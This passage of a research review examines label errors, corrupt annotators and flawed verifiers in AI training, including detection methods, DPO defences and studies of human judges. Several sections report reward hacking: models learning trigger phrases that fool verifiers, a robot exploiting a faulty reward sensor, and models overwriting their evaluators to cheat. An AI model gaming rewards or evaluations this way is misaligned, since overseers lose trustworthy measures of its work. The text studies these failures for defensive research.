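*Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) also describes methods that flag cases on which annotators disagree. These methods need several labels per case and flag honest disagreement as well as errors. Outlier removal discards examples whose features are far from those of others with the same label. It can catch a melanoma labelled "benign" only if the melanoma looks unlike a mole.

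### How the loss signal weakens

When a model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, the logistic loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 3.0 for a wrong one, so almost any cut-off separates them. At 55%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. A cut-off of 1 keeps both labels, and a cut-off of 0.5 discards both, including the correct labels that are most useful for training. A cut-off of 0.7 discards only the labels that contradict the model's prediction. But if corruption has already made most of the labels wrong and the model has learned the wrong answer, the discarded labels are the correct ones. The filter in RIME had similar trouble with the closest pairs of clips.

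*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured how well the loss separates right labels from wrong ones on 25,331 images of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. Li and Wang trained a small classifier on features from an image network that they left unchanged. With 40% of the labels wrong, they compared random errors with errors between similar diagnoses, such as melanoma and mole. When they used the loss to filter the examples and kept about 40% of them, 95% of the kept labels were right with random errors, compared with 82% when the errors were between similar diagnoses.

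When label errors were between similar diagnoses and the filter kept about 60% of the examples, only 68% of the kept labels were right. Choosing at random would have done almost as well, since 60% of all labels were right. Leaving the image network unchanged during training explains part of the problem, because the losses of right and wrong labels overlapped by more than half even when the errors were random. Li and Wang put the usual overlap at 20–30% when training also adjusts the image network.

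Co-Teaching did worse than training without a filter in this experiment. With 40% of the labels swapped between similar diagnoses, its average accuracy across the eight diagnoses was 35%, compared with 54% for standard training. It recognised no cases of three rare diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. This failure was not visible in its overall accuracy, which was 68%. Li and Wang attribute the failure to the rarity of the classes, because Co-Teaching did not collapse on a more balanced set of blood-cell images. A model that has seen few examples of a diagnosis presumably has a high loss on them even when their labels are right, so the filter discards them.

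The same method can fail on human errors. In Fan and Li's comparison, Co-Teaching raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 88% when 17% of the human labels were wrong, but lowered it from 68% to 62% when 40% were wrong. The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* had warned that methods of this kind can get much worse under instance-dependent noise, because they confuse right labels with wrong ones.

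### Corrections that repeat the error

Some methods replace suspicious labels with the model's own predictions, but the model learned from the same corrupted labels. Fan and Li looked at the human-labelled CIFAR-100 images whose labels one such method rated most trustworthy. For these images, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels 99.7% of the time but were correct only 74.7% of the time.

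They also found that training on wrong labels changes how the network represents an image. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly wrong, 29% of the mislabelled images were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the right one in an early layer, compared with 99.7% in a late layer. Fan and Li therefore use the shift between layers as a further sign of a wrong label, but they warn that correctly labelled images near a class boundary can shift in the same way.

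Newer methods do much better than Co-Teaching on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, but in that data the right class is nearly always still the most common label among similar images. A cleaning method can't rely on this for hard-to-judge cases where corruption has made the majority label wrong.

In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) try to avoid false corrections by leaving doubtful cases alone. Their method gives every label a trust score, which falls during training if the label's loss is higher than the model's average loss under its own predictions. For a wrong label, the difference is 2.8 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, but only 0.11 at 55%, so the score is pushed down about 25 times as strongly in the clear case.

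When Moturu and colleagues sorted labels into two groups, "clean" and "noisy", their method changed many correct labels on borderline cases. They added a third group, "ambiguous", whose labels the method leaves unchanged. On one set of medical scans with 20% of the labels wrong, a wrong label had a lower trust score than a right one in 98% of random pairings. But they tested only uniform noise. Corruption confined to borderline cases might well end up in the ambiguous group and go uncorrected.

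### Telling errors from honest disagreement

Experiments with artificial errors can make detection look easier than it is. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead looked for real errors in 500 language questions, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. Each question asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Four annotators answered the questions and explained every label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations with the names removed and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator first labeled a price of $5 as a contradiction, but later withdrew the label because a low minimum does not rule out a high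 maximum.

By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various signals ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows average precision, which is higher when more errors are near the top of the list.

| Signal | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15% |
| Model's confidence in the label during training | 23% |
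| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31% |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 33% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 41% |
| The other annotators' verdicts on the explanations | 47% |
| Votes of the four annotators, with ties broken by the model's confidence | 50% |

Ranking examples by the model's confidence, which is closely related to the loss, was only slightly better than ordering them randomly. Four trained annotators were more useful than 100 crowd workers. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may do better. *EVADE* (2025) reduces human work by using language models to both write and check the explanations.

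This method of defining errors depends on annotators admitting their mistakes. A corrupt judge has no reason to withdraw a false label and can write a plausible explanation for it. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) notes that confusing cases are much easier to find than mislabelled ones without the true labels. A developer may therefore know which cases are hard but not which of them have corrupt labels.

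### Comparing judges with each other

Another approach is to look for corrupt judges instead of corrupt labels. Suppose each honest judge answers a two-choice question correctly with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two honest judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge who is always wrong agrees with an honest judge only when the honest judge is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q. The difference between the two rates is q(2q − 1), which shrinks to zero as q approaches one half.

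A developer can test whether a judge is honest or corrupt by comparing it with honest judges, using a different case for each comparison. The table shows how many comparisons this takes if the developer accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest judge and a 5% chance of clearing a corrupt one.

| Honest accuracy q | Agreement of an honest judge | Agreement of an always-wrong judge | Comparisons needed |
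|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50.5% | 45% | about 890 |
| 0.60 | 52% | 40% | about 180 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 25% | about 17 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 5% | 3 |

After 100 comparisons at q = 0.55, the test would still be wrong about 29% of the time in each direction.

A careful adversary would answer clear questions honestly and corrupt only the hard ones. In the earlier set of 800 clear and 200 hard questions, such a judge would agree with an honest peer on 81.4% of all questions, compared with 82.5% for an honest judge. A developer who pooled all the questions would need about 13,000 comparisons to detect that difference. Comparing judges only on the hard questions would take far fewer, if the developer knows which questions are hard.

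Using more peers per case also helps. The majority vote of 268 honest judges at q = 0.55 is right 95% of the time. It agrees with another honest judge on 54.5% of cases and with an always-wrong judge on 5%, so seven cases are enough to tell the two apart. They require nearly 1,900 peer labels, but the developer can reuse the labels to test many judges. If more than about 9% of the peers are always wrong, however, their majority is usually wrong too, and corrupt judges score better on the test than honest ones.

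Testing a judge takes far fewer questions when the answers are known. An honest judge who answers hard questions correctly with probability q = 0.55 gets four in a row wrong only 4% of the time, while an always-wrong judge does so every time. But questions with known answers tend to be easy, and a corrupt judge can answer those correctly. Harder test questions require answers from a more reliable source, such as experts.

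### What the labels cannot reveal

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) describes two situations in which 70% of the labels on one kind of case are positive. In the first, every case is truly positive and 30% of the labels are wrong. In the second, only 70% of the cases are truly positive, and judges mislabel 10% of the positive cases and 23.3% of the negative ones. With one label per case, it is impossible to distinguish real variation between the cases from labeling errors, even with unlimited data.

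Several labels per case can distinguish the two situations. With three independent labels per case, all three are positive on 34% of cases in the first situation and 51% in the second. Liu and colleagues proved that three such labels per case are necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates when the truth is uncertain. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops one of their assumptions and requires 2C − 1 labels per case for C classes, which is 19 for ten classes.

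Even then, the labels do not show which class is which. Data with 20% of the labels wrong look the same as data in which the true classes are swapped and 80% of the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, to rule out the second possibility. When directed corruption overturns the majority on a hard case, that assumption is false and leads to the wrong answer. The three labels also have to be independent, which they are not if the judges all overlook the same detail.

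Clear cases do not solve the problem either. If the flip rate depends only on the class, a developer can measure it on cases whose right answer is certain, known as anchor points, and apply it to all the others. The two worlds that Im and Grigas constructed contain anchor points, but a developer cannot use them to infer the flip rate on the ambiguous cases.

*Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) studies an easier situation, in which annotators make their usual mistakes on most cases and unusual mistakes on a few. It proves that one annotator's labels are not enough to identify those few cases, but that labels from several annotators can be enough under certain conditions. The approach relies on most errors following a regular pattern, so that the exceptions stand out.

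### Modelling the flips

For preference data, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, make such an assumption explicit. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the probability ε that each comparison has been flipped. It uses the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and their scores. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability p of being better, the loss for that comparison is

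−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

At ε = 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. At ε = 0.5, the comparison has no effect on training, and above 0.5 it pushes the model towards the response recorded as the loser. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the estimates of ε.

Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings for language model answers, and trained a one-billion-parameter model. The model ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO and 54% for the best of the other methods. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 79% with FA-DPO and 67% with the best alternative. The small model's written answers improved less, beating the starting model's answers 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative.

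The experiment suited the method in two ways. The flips came from the same kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, although Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features to make the match less exact. They also removed the pairs with the closest scores, about 30% of the training data, before adding the flips, so the experiment barely tested corruption on close pairs.

The paper's guarantees are partly circular. FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its estimates of ε are accurate, and the estimates become accurate if the model already has the right preferences. The method also cannot represent errors that always favour one side, because ε does not depend on which answer is the recorded winner. If directed corruption lowers the share of right labels on a kind of pair from 55% to 49%, FA-DPO can recover the right preference only by concluding that more than half of those labels were flipped,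 when only 6% were.

### Limiting the damage without finding the errors

Certified defences place a proven limit on the damage that corrupted examples can do, so the developer does not have to identify them. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated upper bounds on the loss an attacker could cause when the defender removes outliers before training. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each corrupted example affects only one classifier, so the guarantee is weakest where the classifiers disagree most. If 1,000 classifiers vote 950 to 50, an attacker must corrupt at least 450 examples to produce a tie. If they vote 550 to 450, 50 may be enough.

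Yang and colleagues' defence for DPO, Trim-K, assumes that at most K comparisons were flipped. It removes the K pairs whose answers differ most in their features, because flipping those could change the gradient most. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The guarantee no longer holds if more than K comparisons were flipped, but setting K too high makes the method remove useful data.

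They tested the defence on the Reddit comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, again measuring the KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker had flipped the pairs with the most different answers, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The targeted attack had raised the divergence to 0.289. A penalty that kept the model close to its starting point reduced this to 0.130 on its own, and adding Trim-K reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. When fewer labels were flipped, the side effects of the defence could outweigh its benefits.

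Trim-K handles corruption on close pairs poorly because it keeps all of them and removes the clearest comparisons, which might have corrected the errors. The theoretical bound on how far an attack can move the model's weights also grows as the average squared difference between the answers shrinks, and the feature that varies least determines the bound. If half of the pairs differ by 0.1 in some feature and the rest do not differ in it, the average for that feature is 0.005. The bound is then at least 200 times looser than if the average were 1 for every feature, other things being equal.

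## How does reinforcement learning change the damage?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that the verifier judges, so training can change how often the verifier makes errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But if one kind of wrong answer reliably earns a reward, the model can learn to produce it, and an initially rare error can become the norm. A model has most to gain from such answers on tasks it rarely solves. Even so, the flaw that did the most damage in experiments was unrelated to task difficulty.

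### Where the training signal comes from

To train reasoning models on a verifier's rewards, developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, describe. The model writes several answers to one task, and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Each answer then gets an advantage:

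A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others each get −0.4. If four pass, they each get 1 and the others each get −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

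With a perfect verifier, 99% of groups of eight attempts have mixed rewards when the model succeeds half the time. This falls to 57% when it succeeds one time in ten, and to 8% when it succeeds or fails only one time in a hundred. The model therefore learns mainly from tasks it sometimes solves, which are model-uncertain cases. This resembles active learning, except that no developer has to select the cases. These tasks are not necessarily hard to judge, since a model may solve an equation only half the time even though the answer key is always right.

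Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a false positive more weight on tasks the model rarely solves. If all eight answers to a task are wrong and one passes by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.6. If four of the other seven answers are instead right and pass, it gets only 0.8.

### How random errors scale the signal

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let FP be the probability that a wrong answer passes and FN the probability that a right one fails. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

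J = 1 − FP − FN

Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves only this difference. Random errors therefore multiply the training signal by J, apart from their effect on the standard deviation. If both error rates equal r, J = 1 − 2r, the same factor as for uniform label noise.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what happens to p, the model's probability of giving a wrong answer. In their simplified version of GRPO, p changes at a rate of

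−η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. At J = 0 the model drifts. Rad and colleagues saw the same turning point when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards.

They conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result, as long as J is positive. In practice, training ends before reaching that result. With a perfect verifier, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors a hundredfold then takes about 100 times as long instead of 10. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model in the Python experiment scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false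 negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The factor J also gives the earlier threshold for hard-to-judge cases. If an honest judge gives the right verdict with probability q, on right and wrong answers alike, J is 2q − 1. If corruption then turns a share s of the verdicts on each kind of answer from right to wrong, J falls to 2(q − s) − 1, which is negative once s exceeds q − ½. A high average J can hide a negative J on some tasks. If J is 0.9 on nine tenths of the tasks and −0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.8, but training on the remaining tenth favours wrong answers.

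### When most rewards are false

Even with a high J, most rewards can go to wrong answers on tasks the model rarely solves. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.75.

| Model's success rate | True rewards per 1,000 answers | False rewards per 1,000 answers | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
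| 1% | 8 | 50 | 86% |

At a success rate of 1%, a perfect verifier would give mixed rewards to 8% of groups of eight answers. The imperfect verifier gives them to about 38%, and in 82% of those groups, none of the answers is right.

If the false positives are random, the model can still learn, because each right answer has an 80% chance of a reward and each wrong one only 5%. The false rewards are also spread thinly over many different wrong answers.

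Now suppose the same 5% consists of one kind of wrong answer that always passes and earns a reward, while right answers earn one 80% of the time. At the start, this wrong answer is also about five times as common as a right answer. Training therefore makes it even more common. As it takes over, the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls from 0.75 toward −0.2. An audit before training would have found the same error rates in both situations.

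### Why a few corrupted rewards can be enough

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem before language models were trained this way. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. If one situation in a thousand has such a fault, a robot that moves at random meets it 0.1% of the time, while one that maximises its observed reward goes there and stays. More data does not help, because the sensor gives the same wrong reading every time.

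Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent cannot reliably learn if the corruption can take any form. They paired each environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption reverses them back. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other, much like a classifier in the two worlds that Im and Grigas constructed. Everitt and colleagues then limited the number of corrupted situations and made the environment easy to move around in, but even agents that tried to allow for the corruption could do almost as badly as possible.

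### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table shows how often each model got new sums right after training.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
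| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

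The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different habit. The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working. Once nearly every answer passed, right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

False negatives did much less damage, since a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models eventually learned the sums.

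To predict when a trigger is harmful, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing it would have under a perfect verifier. A negative value means answers with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. The table shows four of them.

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Average true advantage | Accuracy after training |
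|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

With "reason step by" as the trigger, the model repeated the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar average advantage but was less common, and the model stopped using it before it did any harm. A trigger is also harmless if the model never produces it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", so it learned the sums normally despite the flaw.

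The reliability of a trigger also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not learn to exploit it.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. One-sided tolerance is a form of directed corruption because it rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

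### Reversed rewards on 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could learn despite many false rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on randomly chosen questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. With 40% of the questions reversed, the model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

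These errors gave the model little to exploit. A reversal rewards wrong answers, but the wrong answers to different questions presumably have little in common, while the skills behind the right answers apply to many questions. On questions that the model always or never solves, a reversal also has no effect in GRPO, because all the answers still get the same reward. (Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which does not compare answers within a group.)

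The experiment is also weak evidence about learning new skills. In another test, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the answers grew so long that the model ran out of space. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from skills the model already had.

Weaker models tolerated much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were reversed, according to Gupta and Joshi, although with a J of 0.4 it should only have learned more slowly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across tasks. Qwen2.5-7B did reasonably well on maths even with unreliable rewards, but such rewards did not meaningfully improve Llama on maths or either model on difficult logic puzzles. So models seem to tolerate unreliable rewards best on tasks they are already good at, which supports the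 claim that errors on difficult tasks do more damage.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

When an answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects right answers and rewards the same wrong answer every time the model gives it.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They call a wrong label "inactive" if the model never produces it and "active" if it sometimes does. When the label is inactive, every answer is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the task. Training on an active label makes the mistake more likely. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 maths problems. The table shows its average score on six maths benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

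| Share of labels that are wrong | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Between 30% and 70%, the difference was small, but active labels lowered scores on three benchmarks from other fields by an extra five to eight points. At 90%, active labels made the model worse than it was before training.

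Whether a wrong label is active depends on how hard the task is for the model. If the model always solves the task, the label is inactive and only wastes the task. If the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, the label is active. If it also never finds the right answer, that mistake is the only answer it gives that earns a reward. Fixed errors in an answer key therefore do the most damage on tasks the model has not mastered, if it makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key.

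Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys. They re-examined a dataset whose labels were meant to be wrong answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 16.4% of them were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on maths benchmarks than one trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. During training, the model with wrong labels earned rewards 149% higher on average than with correct labels, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

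At lower rates the damage was modest, with accuracy falling by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong. The damage also varies by model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, while Llama models received high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems.

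One of Zhu and Kang's results does not fit this account. When they replaced every label with a random number between 1 and 1,000, the model performed worse than it had before training, although most of these labels should have been inactive. Perhaps a lucky guess was the only way to earn a reward, so training encouraged guessing.

Human errors in a real dataset also did substantial harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples in which a model must turn a question into a database query, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

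Filtering by loss can backfire here too. In the experiment by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, with half of the labels wrong and active, keeping only small-loss examples lowered the average maths score from 35.5 to 18.1. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the answers to a task got the same reward, so the filter keeps tasks that teach the model nothing.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

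Fixed errors do not always harm the model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short Python programs and compared two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and let some wrong programs through. The replacement had about 105 per task.

Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned rewards 8.4 percentage points higher when trained with the original tests than with the stricter ones. Its accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the loss. The stricter tests also have faults, so not every false positive was a wrong program. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs.

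The false rewards were highly concentrated on tasks with weak tests, rather than on difficult tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks with at least one such program, 46% of the rewards during training were false, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Test quality predicted where false rewards would occur, and task difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction.

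In about 12% of the groups with at least one reward, every rewarded program was a false positive, so training on those groups pushed the model only towards wrong programs. Yet the share of false rewards did not grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in follow-up runs with two other models. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the model apparently had no single way to earn false rewards repeatedly. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or models trained for longer might still find one.

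### When does difficulty matter?

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions between these studies disappear once we distinguish the types of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes. Egashira and colleagues used flaws that the models could learn to trigger, while Zhang's models did not learn to exploit the flaws they faced. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a version of Qwen.

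None of the experiments above moved a fixed number of errors from easy tasks to difficult ones, so they test the effect of difficulty only indirectly. But a simple calculation suggests why difficulty should matter. Suppose a trick makes any answer pass. Without the trick, an answer passes only if it is right, which happens with probability p. The trick raises the expected reward by 1 − p, which is 0.99 on a task the model solves once in a hundred attempts and 0.01 on a task it fails once in a hundred.

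The pressure to learn a trick is therefore strongest on tasks that are hard for the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a supporting result from Wu and Tang, who let models overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models succeeded in cheating most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

The damage can spread beyond the difficult tasks. "Python" worked on every sum, and training with this flaw lowered Qwen's accuracy from 21% to under 1%, so the model could no longer solve sums it had solved before. A language model that acts as the judge can have similar flaws. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with such a judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:", according to Gupta and Joshi. An auditor who checked only difficult tasks could miss such a flaw, because it affects easy tasks too.

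A task's difficulty can also protect a model from the verifier's errors. If the model never solves the task and never produces a wrong answer that passes, it earns no reward and the verifier's flaws have no effect. Finding no false positives in the model's first few thousand answers is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound, since a more capable model may produce answers that the current one can't.

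The danger is greatest when the tasks that a model rarely solves are also hard to judge. In the earlier example, the model succeeded 1% of the time, 5% of wrong answers passed, and 86% of rewards were false. If 20% of wrong answers pass because the tasks are harder to judge, 96% of rewards are false. If those wrong answers share a flaw that judges consistently overlook, the model can learn to reproduce it.

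## How reliable are honest judges on the hardest tasks?

The examples so far assumed that honest judges are right 55% of the time on hard cases. In experiments with difficult questions, their accuracy ranges from 98% to below 40%. It is high when judges can test an answer and low when they have to decide whether an argument is convincing. Below 50%, the honest majority is wrong, and adding more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain.

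To measure judges' accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers somebody knows. Nobody has reliable answers to frontier tasks, which lie at or beyond the limit of what the available judges can assess, so researchers use questions that are hard for the judge but not for an expert. Agreement between judges is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of accuracy. Judges who agree may all be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that annotators comparing two answers often disagree because they want different things.

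### Non-experts with an AI adviser

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran two experiments in which people judged a model's answers in fields they did not know. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, drawn from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Without help, participants were right 55% of the time.

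Participants then questioned GPT-3.5 about each problem. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly, so participants would have scored 75% by accepting those answers. After the conversation, they were right 71% of the time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options, but this made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

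A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) in which the model's direct answer was wrong, compared with about 82% of the cases in which it was right. Even the 37.5% was partly luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to notice. Participants who had read arguments for both options did better than other participants when the model was wrong.

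The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The experimenters hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research for each question, written by GPT-4.

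GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the research list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer would have. On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the online research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right.

Many participants seem to have treated a failure to find counter-evidence as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Experts who reviewed the research lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

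Trusting the model is sensible for a judge who cannot answer the question and knows that the model is usually right. But when the model is wrong, the judges who trust it all lean towards the same wrong answer, which has the same effect as directed corruption.

This strategy may also explain an encouraging earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions, they found that people did best when they did not consult the model at all, and that wrong answers were more common after longer conversations. Participants may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's word on the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

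Both experiments used old models, non-expert judges and two-option questions. Recchia and colleagues say their results are weak evidence about more elaborate forms of oversight and that the bias may be weaker where checking is easier.

### Experts looking for flaws

Experts do much better on some material, but not all. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built several collections of correct and flawed solutions and measured how well additional experts could tell them apart. The table shows how often the experts' verdicts matched the reference verdict and what share of the flawed solutions they noticed.

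| Material | Judge | Verdicts that matched | Flaws noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | One clinician | 58% | 44% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | One lawyer | 90% | 82% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 91% | 90% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | One expert | 92% | 87% |
| Python programs | One programmer | 98% | 98% |

The medical answers were unusually misleading. They came from a version of GPT-4, and the experimenters chose questions so that 80% of its answers were wrong. The clinicians who helped build the question set could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each five-option question, but each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time.

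The clinicians in the table approved 92% of the right answers, but also 56% of the wrong ones. Because most answers in the collection were wrong, about 61% of the approved answers were wrong. Noticing that an answer is flawed is also easier than finding the flaw. On the flawed medical answers, the clinicians identified the same problem as the reference clinician only 34% of the time.

The programs were deceptive too, at least for a model, since every buggy one had fooled GPT-4. But programmers can run a program, and they were asked to support each verdict with test cases, including one that the program failed if they thought it was wrong. People found these programs easy to judge even though the model did not, so a model's failures do not show which cases are hard for human judges.

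All these figures probably overstate accuracy on the hardest cases. For the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments, the experimenters dropped the 16% to 20% of sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed. They also dropped 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither of the two clinicians who first answered them had chosen the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, but some of the questions may have been too difficult for the clinicians.

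Expectations affected at least one expert's judgments. Halfway through, the experimenters told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The doctor who had reviewed every question then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The warning made no measurable difference to the other clinicians.

### AI judges and stronger writers

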